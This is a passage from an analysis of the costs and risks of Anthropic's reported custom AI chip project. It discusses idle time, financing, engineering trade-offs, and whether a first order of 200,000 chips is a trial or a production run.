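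Idle time has a similar effect, because most of the cost is the same whether or not the chip is working. A chip as efficient as a TPU would roughly break even if it were busy only 58 percent as much of the time as the TPU. Anthropic could end up with idle chips if it designed a model that didn't suit them, or if the software was late. It has some protection because, according to Forlini, it spent years building a system that assigns work to whichever suppliers' chips suit it best. Anthropic could use that system to give its own chips the jobs they do well, but this would take work away from capacity it may already be paying for.

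Financing could add another cost. The hardware for 200,000 chips would cost $5.4 billion under the assumptions above. If Anthropic borrowed that amount at 8.5 percent instead of 5.75 percent because Broadcom wouldn't support the loan, and repaid it evenly over five years, it would pay about $370 million more in interest, or three-quarters of the design cost. Anthropic could avoid borrowing, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion.

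Anthropic has so much cash that engineers may be harder to spare than money. The people who write software for the new chip could instead make Claude run faster on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs. A 1 percent improvement across those chips would be worth about $700 million a year at the coming year's spending. That is nearly two-thirds of what a first run of the new chip would save if it matched the TPU. Anthropic can hire more engineers, but few people know both the chips and the models well enough to do this work.

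### Is 200,000 chips a trial?

TechPowerUp suggested that the small first run is a test of the project, and Design & Reuse reprinted the suggestion. This is the writer's interpretation, and no source at Anthropic has confirmed it.

A first run would save Anthropic at most about $1 billion a year, and Anthropic would have to support another kind of chip that makes up only 3 percent of its capacity. The gain is small for that much work unless larger runs follow. The second version of a chip also usually benefits from the software and lessons of the first. If the project failed completely, Anthropic would lose about $6.2 billion spent on design, software and hardware, which is less than 5 percent of its cash.

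Anthropic would need far fewer than 200,000 chips to test whether the design works. The full order would fill nearly 2,800 racks of 72 chips and need a site with more power than the 300 megawatts reported for Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented because it was short of computing capacity. A few dozen racks, holding a few thousand chips, would be enough to test the chips, cooling and network with real models. A company that wanted only a technical test would order those first and decide on the rest later.

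An order of 200,000 chips makes more sense as a small first generation that Anthropic expects to use for paying customers than as a trial. It is large enough to bring the design cost down to $2,500 per chip and to give Samsung a reason to reserve production capacity. It could still be a trial if Anthropic can cancel part of the order after testing the first chips, but none of the October reports describes the terms.
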